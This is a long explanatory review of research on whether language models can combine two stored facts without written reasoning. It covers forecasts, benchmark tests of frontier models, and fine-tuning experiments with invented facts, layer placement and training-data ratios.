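In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that future language models would still struggle to compose facts without chain of thought. He posted two questions about this on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts. The easier one, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, was whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Both had a deadline of 2026.

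Greenblatt tested both questions. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier one correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. He concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes".

It was uncertain whether his tests met the rules, because he gave Gemini worked examples to keep it from reasoning, and the markets probably did not allow such examples. He later found a way to do without them on the harder question. It also seems to have been unclear when the website was deciding an outcome. The market for the easier question stood at 90% at one point. In September 2026, Subramani noted that a Gao market on fact composition was still open at 68%, although it should have closed at the end of 2025.

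A model could also do well on one famous question by luck, so Greenblatt built larger sets of similar questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of the additions right, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number matched the total, Gemini's score fell to 36.0% and Opus's to 7.3%. The two sets used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Both models surely know which element has which atomic number, but they had difficulty using that knowledge after working out the number internally.

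The harder question is more relevant to the small-model results because it requires a second lookup that starts from an unstated result. Only one of the models that Greenblatt reports on succeeded at it more often than not. The easier question has no bridge entity, because a model can look up the numbers for uranium and Euler separately and then add them. Success on it is impressive, but the question resembles the comparison task that small transformers learned to generalize, so success is not evidence that a model can use a fact as a second hop if the fact never played that role in training.

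### GPT-6 Astra

Models released later in 2026 can follow longer chains. Earlier tests had suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written reasoning, competition mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, up from two or three minutes for previous models. Subramani suspected at first that Astra had seen those problems in training, so he wrote 24 new questions and used them to compare Astra with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

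He told both models to answer immediately and asked each question at least 20 times. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. He estimates that Astra can handle chains of about four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, while Sol can handle two or three.

One of Subramani's questions starts from the city where Albert Einstein was born. The model has to find the longest river through that city, the capital city farthest downstream on that river, and the inventor that capital's airport is named after. It then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. He also asked shorter versions that gave one or more of the intermediate answers.

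| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's city of birth | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Most surnames have between four and about ten letters, so a model could guess the element fairly often. Astra's 20% on the longest version is only four correct answers, which may be no better than luck. But guessing doesn't explain its other scores well. All four versions have the same answer, so a model that kept making the same guess would score about equally on each. Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, as one would expect if it was following the links.

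Subramani's test was informal. Asking the same question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. He did not try to write a representative set of questions, and he suggests that someone else repeat the work with more models and proper error estimates.

Astra may also not be an ordinary transformer, which complicates using it to judge the small-model results. In September 2026, Raschka, who writes about language model design, discussed rumors that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once in each forward pass. Subramani thinks looping could explain Astra's results, since it would give the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. OpenAI has attributed the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence, and says the depth of Astra's computation is within a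 factor of two of GPT-4's.

If Astra is a looped transformer, its success would fit the results of Kohli and colleagues, whose looped transformer could compose isolated facts when an ordinary one could not. If it isn't, its success on long chains is more surprising, because it would need to have facts available at several depths. Until OpenAI publishes the design, Astra's scores show what a leading model can do but are weak evidence about the limits of standard transformers.

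### Why the scores do not settle the second-hop prediction

The small-model results sharply distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution composition. To apply the same distinction to a natural question, a researcher would need to know how the training text used each fact. For example, Nebraska's state flower is the goldenrod. If the training text mentioned "the flower of the state where Warren Buffett was born", this fact served as a second hop, because Buffett was born in Nebraska and the phrase does not name the state. If the text only ever gave the flower next to the word "Nebraska", the fact did not serve as a second hop. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can check which is true for this fact, let alone for every fact in a test.

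The filter in SOCRATES makes it less likely that the training data paired the first entity with the answer, but the data could still contain many combinations that reach the second fact from other entities. Greenblatt's strange chains have the same limitation. Hardly anyone would link Pushkin's age to a state flower, but plenty of people may have linked that flower to its state in some other indirect way, so the training data may already use the fact as a second hop even though the question is new.

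Even with complete access to the training text, researchers couldn't always tell whether a passage counts as an inferred fact. The distinction is clear in the synthetic experiments because the researchers wrote the training examples in a fixed format, but ordinary writing has many cases in between. A biography might say that Buffett was born in Nebraska and, a sentence later, that the state's flower is the goldenrod. This connects both facts, but the passage names the bridge entity, so a model can learn to predict the second sentence without working it out. It is an open question whether such a passage would teach composition in the way that an inferred fact does. Balesni and colleagues suggest that success with real-world facts may depend partly on facts having appeared together in pretraining.

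Because of this uncertainty, the same score can have very different explanations. Suppose that 60% of the second-hop facts in Greenblatt's test had served as second hops in Gemini 3 Pro's training, and that the model could use all of these and no others. It would score 60%, as the second-hop prediction implies. But the model would also score 60% if it could use any fact as a second hop and succeeded 60% of the time, whether or not the fact had served as one in training. In that case, the prediction would be wrong.

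Individual failures are just as hard to interpret. When Gemini 3 Pro fails a multi-hop question about a state flower, the fact about the flower may have been a second hop in training too rarely or never, or the model may have failed at an earlier link. Small transformers eventually answered nearly all in-distribution questions. If a large model behaves the same way, its frequent failures imply either that many facts are out-of-distribution or that training stopped before the model had fully learned to compose facts, but the scores don't show which.

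Comparing models doesn't solve the problem either. Gemini 3 Pro is much better at composition than GPT-4, but it probably also differs in size, depth, training data and length of training, and the companies have not published enough detail to separate the effects of these differences. A rise in scores between generations is therefore consistent with all three predictions, about training length, ratio and depth.

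The scores show that a large model can know nearly every individual fact in a test and still fail to combine many of them, as small transformers do. They also show that models trained on ordinary text can combine some facts in unfamiliar ways, despite the limits found in small models trained on synthetic facts. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more of Greenblatt's two-hop questions than it could have by guessing, and it is unlikely to have memorized the answers to such odd combinations.

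## What happens when a pretrained model is taught invented facts?

When a large pretrained model learns two invented facts through fine-tuning, it can recite both but usually cannot combine them without writing out the steps. It does better when only one fact is invented and it knew the other from pretraining. These experiments avoid the main problem with natural facts, because the researchers know how often each invented fact appeared in training and in which role. They are therefore the most direct test of the second-hop prediction, that a fact never used as a second hop in training cannot serve as one later.

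### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues taught their fictional couples to four models: Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For each of the 450 chains with worked combinations, the training data included four questions. Two were about single facts, such as whom Russ is married to and where Hay was born. The other two were about where Russ's spouse was born, one with an immediate answer and one with a step-by-step answer. For each of the 243 test chains, the data included only the two single-fact questions. Each question was worded 30 ways, giving (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples. Each model was trained on every example once.

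All four models learned the single facts. They did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but all four scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.

A score like this could hide partial learning. If a model gives the right city a probability of 10% and a wrong city 15%, it answers wrongly even though it has learned something. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer more probability. They could do this for Llama and Qwen. Throughout training, the loss on the right answers was almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random between questions, so the models did not give the right city noticeably more probability than a wrong one.

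Llama also stayed at chance when the training data left out the step-by-step answers and when it contained only single facts, so the worked combinations made no difference to this result.

### Two attempted repairs

One possible cause was that the model stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on the first-hop facts, updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the second-hop facts, updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on the two-hop questions, updating all layers. They ran this sequence twice because a model tends to forget earlier material when it trains on one type of data at a time. The loss on unseen two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

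The researchers also tried to make the model work out the bridge entity. Ordinary training depends only on the words the model produces, so it treats a memorized answer the same as one composed from facts. They added a second objective, which pushed the model's internal state in the 10th of its 32 layers to match or predict the spouse's name at the point where the question mentions the spouse. The model learned to do this for the chains with worked combinations but not for the test chains, apparently because it had memorized the bridge entities for the questions it trained on.

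This suggests that the first hop was also failing, at least in that layer. In Ye and colleagues' small transformers, the bridge entity was usually readable even when it came from an isolated fact. The small-model results may therefore predict the right outcome for the couples without fully explaining it. Balesni and colleagues also note that their added objective does nothing to make the model use the bridge entity for a second lookup.

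### Facts that appear together

Llama could answer some unseen two-hop questions immediately if both facts in a chain had always appeared in the same training document. Adding a few sentences between the two facts about the heights and hobbies of the couple in the chain made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss stayed better than chance.

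It isn't clear that the model composed facts here. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn a shortcut that links Russ directly to Showing. The extra couples don't fully rule this out. A model that had only learned which four cities appeared in Russ's document could pick the right one a quarter of the time, and its loss would also be better than chance.

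Llama also succeeded on some questions without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts about the relevant couple and ten others in random order. This agrees with Greenblatt's experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains through tables in its prompt.

Even the ability to combine facts in a prompt may appear only late in pretraining. Allen-Zhu gave models a prompt with three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The models then had to give a birth year that they could find only by combining one of these statements with one of the stated years. Most models stayed near the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Llama 3 8B is about the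 same size, but Meta trained it on many times as much text.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama only the first hop and relied on pretraining for the second. For example, they taught it the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. Llama had already learned facts about Scala in pretraining, such as that Martin Odersky created it, so the researchers could ask for the creator or release year of Nadia's favorite language.

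They made 17 small datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and tested 63 types of two-hop question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. Without chain of thought, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled answers.

The 20% figure understates how often the model combined facts it knew. If nearly all its successes came from the 65% of questions for which it knew the natural fact, it succeeded on about 31% of those (20/65). That still leaves a compositionality gap of around 69%. Results varied widely between types of entity.

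Balesni and colleagues' claim that shortcuts cannot explain these successes may be slightly too strong. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess the country from the name. But a name gives no such clue to someone's favorite programming language. The result is still good evidence that a large model can compose facts it learned separately.

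### Did the small models predict this?

The failure with two invented facts could have been expected from the small-model results, partly because the ratio of inferred to atomic facts (φ) was low. The 450 chains with worked combinations contain 900 atomic facts and 450 inferred facts, so φ = 450/900 = 0.5. In Wang and colleagues' main run, φ was 7.2.

By their method of counting stored facts, a model that memorizes the couples has to store 900 atomic facts and 450 combined answers, or 1,350 in total. A model that composes also has to store 1,350, because it needs the 900 atomic facts and a second copy of the 450 that serve as second hops. Composing therefore takes as much storage as memorizing, which supports Balesni and colleagues' own concern that their fixed ratio put too little pressure on the model to compose.

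The training was also short. Llama and Qwen went through the data once, without weight decay, whereas Wang and colleagues' transformer needed about 1,100 passes and learned faster with stronger weight decay. These comparisons are rough, because a pretrained model may already be able to compose facts and only need the new ones in a usable form.

The roles of the facts are therefore more informative than the ratio. Both facts in each of the 243 test chains appeared in training only on their own, so every test question was out of distribution in both hops. Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer never learned to answer questions of this kind. The design didn't allow an easier, in-distribution test. Each invented person has only one spouse and each spouse only one birthplace, so the 900 facts in the 450 worked combinations can't form any others.

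The invented fact in the hybrid experiment was also isolated, but it served only as the first hop. The natural fact may well have served as a second hop in pretraining, for example in a sentence about the creator of the language that the software Apache Spark is written in. If so, the hybrid questions match the arrangement that Ye and colleagues found to work in small transformers, where the first hop is an isolated fact and the second is an in-distribution fact.

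This match is an inference from the two designs. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that models could combine a fine-tuned fact with a pretrained one, and left the contrast with pairs of invented facts to future work. They considered whether models represent fine-tuned facts differently from pretrained ones, but this alone doesn't explain why a model can combine one of each. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases did not explain the contrast.

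They don't mention that the two sets of questions are worded differently. A hybrid question has the form "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?", so the model can finish the first lookup before it reads what the second one is, as in Ye and colleagues' symbolic format. A question about couples has the form "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", which mentions the city first. This difference could have made the hybrid questions easier.

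The small-model results also conflict on this case. The models in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* failed with isolated first hops as well, so a pretrained model should have failed on the hybrid questions too if those results carried over.

### The reverse case

The experiments so far are also consistent with a simpler rule, that a model can combine two facts if it learned at least one of them in pretraining. An experiment could distinguish this rule from the second-hop prediction by using a natural fact as the first hop and an invented fact as the second. The model should fail if the second-hop prediction is right and succeed if the simpler rule is right.

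Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested both arrangements on OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities. In one experiment, where the invented fact was the first hop, the model learned facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In the other, where the invented fact was the second hop, it learned facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The training data contained only single facts, each in one wording, and the model saw each fact eight times.

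Feng and colleagues reported mean rank instead of accuracy. They sorted the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them and counted how many wrong answers came ahead of the right one. A mean rank of 0 is perfect, and random guessing averages 9.5.

When the invented fact was the first hop, the mean rank fell from 9.25 before fine-tuning to 0.00 afterwards. When it was the second hop, the mean rank fell from 9.50 to 1.80, which is worse than the first-hop result but far better than guessing. Only one of the 20 landmark names, N Seoul Tower, reveals the landmark's city.

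A mean rank of 1.80 over 20 questions means that the model ranked a total of 36 wrong names ahead of the right ones. It could have answered most questions correctly and done badly on a few, or it could have ranked the right name second or third almost every time, so we can't tell from the mean how many questions it got right.

The second-hop prediction is therefore wrong as a strict rule. The model had seen the fact about Tokyo's mayor only on its own and in one wording, but it could still make some use of that fact as a second hop.

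### Where the new fact goes

Feng and colleagues also tested the explanation behind the prediction by repeating the fine-tuning while letting only some of OLMo's 32 layers change. The table gives the resulting mean ranks on the two-hop questions.

| Layers that could change | Invented fact as first hop | Invented fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 only | 0.10 | 6.60 |
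| Last 8 only | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the single facts perfectly whether it learned them in the first 24 layers or the last eight, but the layers determined whether the facts worked as first hops (the first 24) or second hops (the last eight). When only the last eight layers changed, the mean rank was 0.50, so at most 10 wrong names came ahead of the right ones across the 20 questions, and the model must have answered at least half of them correctly.

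In a related test, they fine-tuned all the layers and then restored the last eight to their original state. The model could still name the mayor of Tokyo almost every time, but the mean rank on the second-hop questions rose from 1.80 to 6.30. The model still stored the fact, but no longer in layers where a second lookup could easily use it.

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, a second hop needs a copy of the fact in the upper layers, and training on an isolated fact does not put one there. These results support the first claim but go against the second, because ordinary fine-tuning on isolated facts stored them in both the lower and upper layers of OLMo.

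The wording of the facts may help explain the difference. "The mayor of Tokyo is" and "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple is" begin and end with the same words, and in both the model has to produce the name right after "is". Learning the single fact might therefore store it at a point where the two-hop question can use it. Venuto and Venuto had to add a placeholder to their symbolic facts to get a similar alignment. When they added it to only some of the isolated facts, their small model could compose only part of the time. English sentences may sometimes provide the alignment without any special format.

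Another possible reason is that OLMo's pretraining data probably mentioned the real mayors of these cities, sometimes in sentences that did not name the city. The fact about John Doe was new, but the model may already have learned to look up the mayor of Tokyo as a second step, and fine-tuning may only have changed the answer. The small models had no earlier training that could have taught them to use the isolated facts as a second step. A stricter test would use an invented relation, so that the model could not have learned the second lookup during pretraining.

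The result also depends on the training settings. With a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo learned the facts equally well but was much worse at the two-hop questions. Feng and colleagues found weaker effects in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. All three could use invented facts as first hops at some learning rates. They did worse with second hops, although the mean rank still improved clearly in every repeated run. So the small-model results correctly predict that the second hop is harder, but wrongly predict that it is impossible.

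### Learning the facts before the combinations

Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns how to combine facts when it reads a combination whose separate facts it already knows. It could memorize the combination or learn to work it out from the facts it has stored. If they are right, a model that reads all the combinations before the separate facts should learn less about how to combine facts, even if the training data are otherwise the same.

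To test this, the researchers assigned an animal to each of the 20 cities. The training data used one made-up verb to link 80 people to cities and another to link them to the matching animals, but never linked a city to an animal directly. The researchers then taught the model the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could give their animals. It did much better if it had learned the 80 people's cities before their animals, or both together, than if it had learned the animals first, even though it learned the training sentences in all three cases.

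To check that the model hadn't just memorized the animals, the researchers took the parameter changes from learning them and added these to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The mean rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The mean rank of the animals from the original pairings also improved, to 3.30, so the model had also memorized some of them.

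This experiment had only one combination for every stated fact, far fewer than in Wang and colleagues' network. But the 80 combinations share just 20 links between cities and animals. A model that memorizes has to store 80 + 80 = 160 facts, while one that composes needs only 80 + 20 = 100. With the fictional couples, each second-hop fact appears in only one combination, so composing doesn't reduce the number of facts to store. The storage explanation fits both results, and it shows that φ can be misleading unless we also know how many combinations share the same second hop. But it doesn't explain the effect of order, because the facts and combinations were the same regardless of order.

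### Why two invented facts still fail

The results for the different arrangements don't fit together easily:

| First hop | Second hop | What the small-model results suggest | Result without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | Failure | Chance in all four models tested by Balesni and colleagues |
| Invented | Natural | Success, if the natural fact has served as a second hop | About 20% correct for Balesni and colleagues; mean rank 0.00 for Feng and colleagues |
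| Natural | Invented | Failure | Mean rank 1.80 for Feng and colleagues, where guessing gives 9.5 |

The models in the couples experiment did no better than chance at combining two invented facts, even when measured by loss, the more sensitive measure. If an invented fact can serve as either hop, we would expect them to succeed at least occasionally. The second-hop prediction can't explain the failure on its own, because Feng and colleagues showed that an invented second hop is not always an obstacle.

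The bridge entity may explain the difference. In both hybrid arrangements, the model knew this entity from pretraining (Scala or Tokyo, for example), whereas in the couples experiment it is an invented person who appears in only two atomic facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it forms a representation of Hay that works for producing the name but may not work for looking up another fact about Hay. Tokyo has appeared in many sentences both as the answer and as the subject of a fact, so pretraining could have made its representations in the two roles compatible.

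If this is right, the couples experiment failed for a reason the small-model experiments didn't examine. Every entity in Wang and colleagues' network had 20 facts of its own, so even their out-of-distribution questions used well-known bridge entities. Researchers could test this by teaching a model many other facts about Hay, including some combinations, while keeping Hay's marriage and birthplace isolated. If the model could then say where Russ's spouse was born, the unfamiliar bridge would have been the main problem.

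Feng and colleagues' results also raise doubts about whether the couples' facts were put in the right layers. Balesni and colleagues placed the second-hop facts in layers 12 to 24 of Llama's 32, but in OLMo, facts learned in the first 24 layers were of little use as second hops. The two models may be organized differently, and Llama's final training stage changed all of its layers. Still, the attempt may have failed because the second-hop facts were not in high enough layers. Repeating it with those facts in the last eight layers would better test whether storage order matters.

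### Which natural facts can a model build on?

Natural facts also differ in how easily a model can use them to learn something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by inventing relations that depend on real ones. For example, they might assign a crab to every place in Europe and a zebra to every place in Asia, then teach a model that the emblem of Paris in a fictional novel is the crab. The model is never told the rule. They then test whether it also gives the crab for Munich, which was not in the training data.

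Mehri and Schütze distinguish this from ordinary two-hop questions, because nothing guarantees that Munich has the same emblem as Paris. But a model can succeed by combining its knowledge that Munich is in Europe with a learned link from Europe to the crab. This resembles a natural first hop followed by an invented second hop, except that the training data never states the second link directly and only includes facts that follow from it.

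The researchers tested 70 relations on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but its success on the held-out places and people varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of success was how accurately a simple classifier could read the original relation from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. For example, the classifier had to get "Europe" from the model's state at the word "Paris", using only weighted sums of the numbers in that state. Within each model, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy on a relation and the model's success on the invented version was between 0.87 and 0.92.

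How well the model could recall the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. Much of this correlation arose because facts that models recall well also tend to be linearly readable. After controlling for readability, the correlation for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58. After controlling for recall, the correlation for readability was still between 0.79 and 0.86. It remained at 0.70 or higher after also controlling for the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the names appear in a large public collection of text.

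The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. For example, a model that gave Munich the zebra was treating Munich as if it were in Asia. The classifier's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. For the pretrained model's own three most likely answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%, respectively.

These are correlations, and the study did not test whether making a relation more readable improves generalization. The classifier reads the model's state at the name, before the model has processed which relation the sentence is about. One possible explanation is therefore that the model retrieves readable facts as soon as it processes the name, so they are ready for use in a later step.

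The small-model counts leave this difference out, because they include how often a fact appears and in which role, but not how the model represents it. In a test of the ratio prediction on natural facts, if some facts are much more readable than others, that difference could look like an effect of φ, even when the model recalls them all equally well.

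## Do fact frequency, worked combinations and varied wording explain the differences?

Worked combinations explain more of the differences than fact frequency or varied wording. In small models, they largely determine which facts a model can compose. Varied wording affects whether a model can recall a fact, but it has not been enough on its own to make models compose facts. Frequency clearly affects recall, but no published study appears to have isolated its effect on two-hop questions in large models.

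Synthetic training sets are very uniform. In Wang and colleagues' network, each entity has exactly 20 facts, and each fact appears once per pass through the data. Every fact is written in the same format, as a short string of symbols.

Ordinary text mentions some things far more often than others. *LMEnt* (2025) counts the links to each entity in a training corpus made from Wikipedia. About 993,000 entities have a single link, while 13,000 have more than 1,000. Roughly three quarters of the linked entities have ten links or fewer. The corpus used to train the OLMo-2 models is much larger but just as uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 441 million mentions of China in that corpus and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Most places and people are mentioned far less often than Luxembourg.

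Frequency, wording and combinations usually vary together. People write about famous entities more often, with more varied wording and in connection with more facts. Comparing famous entities with obscure ones therefore can't show which of the three matters, so the most useful experiments change one while holding the others fixed.

### Adding combinations to real facts

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to produce grokking with real facts. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, and put its ratio of inferred to atomic facts (φ) at about 0.5. Each question in their samples comes with two supporting facts, so this ratio follows from the design of the question set and is weak evidence about the ratio in ordinary text.

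For composition, they started with 200 atomic facts and 100 inferred ones. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini to generate more, and accepted that some would be false. The final set had 800 atomic facts and 5,000 inferred ones, so φ was 5,000/800 = 6.25, close to the 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run. They did the same for comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, and reached a φ of 8. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on each set for up to about 300,000 steps.

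| Type of question | φ after adding data | In distribution | Out of distribution | Out of distribution, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 8 | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Composition | 6.25 | 93% | 7% | 3% |

With the added data, only the comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA reached the accuracy of up to 95–100% given in the paper's abstract. These questions have no bridge entity, and many are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would already get about half of them right. For out-of-distribution composition, increasing φ more than tenfold raised accuracy only from 3% to 7%.

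Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with invented facts, where comparison extended to isolated facts but composition did not. Abramov and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia but trained a small model of about 124 million parameters, so their results extend the small-model findings to real facts but not to large models.

The 93% is harder to interpret because Abramov and colleagues describe in-distribution questions in two ways. They first define them as new combinations of facts that appeared in other combinations, which is the usual meaning. Elsewhere, they write that these questions reuse combinations of entities and relations from training, and they describe the high score as memorization of familiar patterns. If the second description is right, the score is weak evidence of composition. They also give no in-distribution composition score for the original data, and the added data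 changed the number of facts and questions as well as φ. The experiment is consistent with the ratio prediction, that models learn composition faster when φ is higher, but does not test it cleanly.

When Abramov and colleagues replaced the short facts in the comparison task with full Wikipedia paragraphs, the model learned more slowly and generalized less well, which suggests that fixed formats make learning easier.

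Zhang and Chen varied the number of combinations more directly, using invented facts. They raised the number of two-hop training sentences from 10,000 to 20,000, or from two to four per atomic fact. Their comparison models improved on in-distribution questions but not on out-of-distribution ones. Practice at combining some facts does not seem to help models combine others, at least in ordinary small transformers.

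### How high can φ go?

In Wang and colleagues' network, φ could not go much above 19, because each bridge entity had only about 19 usable facts. Abramov and colleagues derive a general version of this limit. If entities have *b* facts on average, φ cannot be much higher than *b* for two hops, or *b* to the power of *n* − 1 for *n* hops.

For example, a family database with 1,000 people and 3,000 facts, each linking one person to another, has *b* = 3. That gives about 3,000 × 3 = 9,000 possible two-hop combinations, so φ is at most about 3. Abramov and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers slowly learned to compose facts at φ = 3.6. By that standard, the database has too few facts per person, even if the training text states every possible combination.

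However, the limit assumes that facts link entities at random. Real facts often lead to the same few well-known entities, which can raise φ far above *b*. Suppose a database contains the birthplaces of 100 people born in France and 50 facts about France, each leading to a different entity, such as Paris or the euro. It has 150 facts and 151 entities, so *b* is about 1. But each of the 100 birthplace facts combines with each of the 50 facts about France, which gives 5,000 combinations and a φ of about 33.

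An average for the whole database would hide how much the facts differ in how often they can be the second hop. A fact about France can be the second hop in 100 combinations, while a fact about one of the people can't be the second hop in any, because no other fact leads to that person. Ordinary text probably has the same kind of imbalance, with many combinations that pass through countries and very few that pass through obscure people.

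These calculations count the possible combinations, but a model learns from the ones people write down. Ye and colleagues assume that ordinary text contains many combinations, while Abramov and colleagues describe real-world knowledge as too sparse for grokking. Neither group measured how often ordinary text combines facts without naming the bridge entity, and the ratio prediction depends on that frequency.

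### People who never appear in a combination

Karmim and colleagues tested the effect of exposure with their synthetic biographies. They split the 100,000 invented people in half. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and one friend and one enemy from the same half. The pretraining text included biographies of everyone but mentioned combined facts, such as the birthplace of someone's friend, only for people in the first half.

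After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first half. They then tested it on the rest of the first half, whose combined facts had appeared in pretraining, and on the second half, whose combined facts had not.

The nine formats differed in whether they named the bridge entity and whether they used English sentences or structured records. The table shows two-hop accuracy for four of them.

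| Text added to the biographies | People seen in combinations | People never seen in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") | 2% | 2% |
| Records that leave out the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |

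The added sentences did not help on their own when they named the friend. This affects estimates of φ in ordinary text, where a passage connecting two facts may name the bridge entity. If Karmim and colleagues' result carries over, such passages do little to teach composition, and a count of worked combinations should include only text that leaves the bridge unstated. The result may not carry over completely, because Balesni and colleagues' Llama model answered some two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in the same document, although it may have used a shortcut.

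It isn't clear how much of the 76% comes from composition. The pretraining text contained two-hop statements about the people in this test, and only the questions about them were new. A model that had memorized "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" could answer a question about the friend's birthplace without knowing who the friend was.

Another of Karmim and colleagues' measurements points in this direction. Two-hop accuracy with the best format was 76% overall, but 60% when they counted only the questions for which the model also got both single facts right. A model that composes facts should do better when it knows both. If the two numbers come from comparable runs, many of the correct answers must have been to questions where the model failed to give one of the single facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations about particular people from the added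 text instead of a reusable method.

For people who had never appeared in a combination, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% in every format. Missing knowledge partly explains this in some cases, because the added text took up 70% of most training mixtures and left less room for biographies. With one format, the model answered only 40% of single-fact questions about these people. With the best format, it answered 82% but still failed almost every two-hop question.

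Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent composition requires exposure to combinations during pretraining. They did not test this in large models, as their biggest had 774 million parameters. They report results across model sizes only for training text without added combinations, where two-hop accuracy was 1% at 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters.

For larger models, they rely on argument. They cite Press and colleagues, who found a compositionality gap in models with up to 175 billion parameters, and reason that extra parameters cannot make up for something missing from the training data. That gap is weak evidence about exposure, because nobody knows which facts those models had seen in combinations. The argument about parameters is plausible, but a large model might learn a more general way of composing from the many combinations in its training text and apply it to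 other facts. Feng and colleagues' OLMo model made some use of an invented fact as a second hop after seeing it only on its own, so the strict version of the claim is probably wrong for large models.

Small models don't strictly need to see a fact in a combination before they can compose it, either. Venuto and Venuto got a small transformer to compose isolated facts by presenting them in a second format, without including those facts in any combination. Karmim and colleagues did not try anything equivalent for the people in their second half, whose facts appeared only in ordinary biographies. Their nine formats show that adding combinations about some people doesn't help with others, but they don't rule out other methods.

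### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A fixed format also hides a problem with single facts, because the symbolic experiments test small models with questions in the same form as their training data. Users of a large model can ask about a fact in a form that never appeared in its training text.

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed how much this can matter in a 2023 paper from the same series as Allen-Zhu's work on architecture. They wrote one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, always giving the facts in the same order. After pretraining on the biographies, a small transformer could recite them almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

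The model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. More repetition and a larger model did not fix the problem. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, still could not answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning set.

Varying the text did fix it. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled. Each change also helped on its own, with five wordings in the same sentence order giving 41% and one wording in five different orders giving 70%. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the model and training settings the same, so the improvement came from variety, not extra training.

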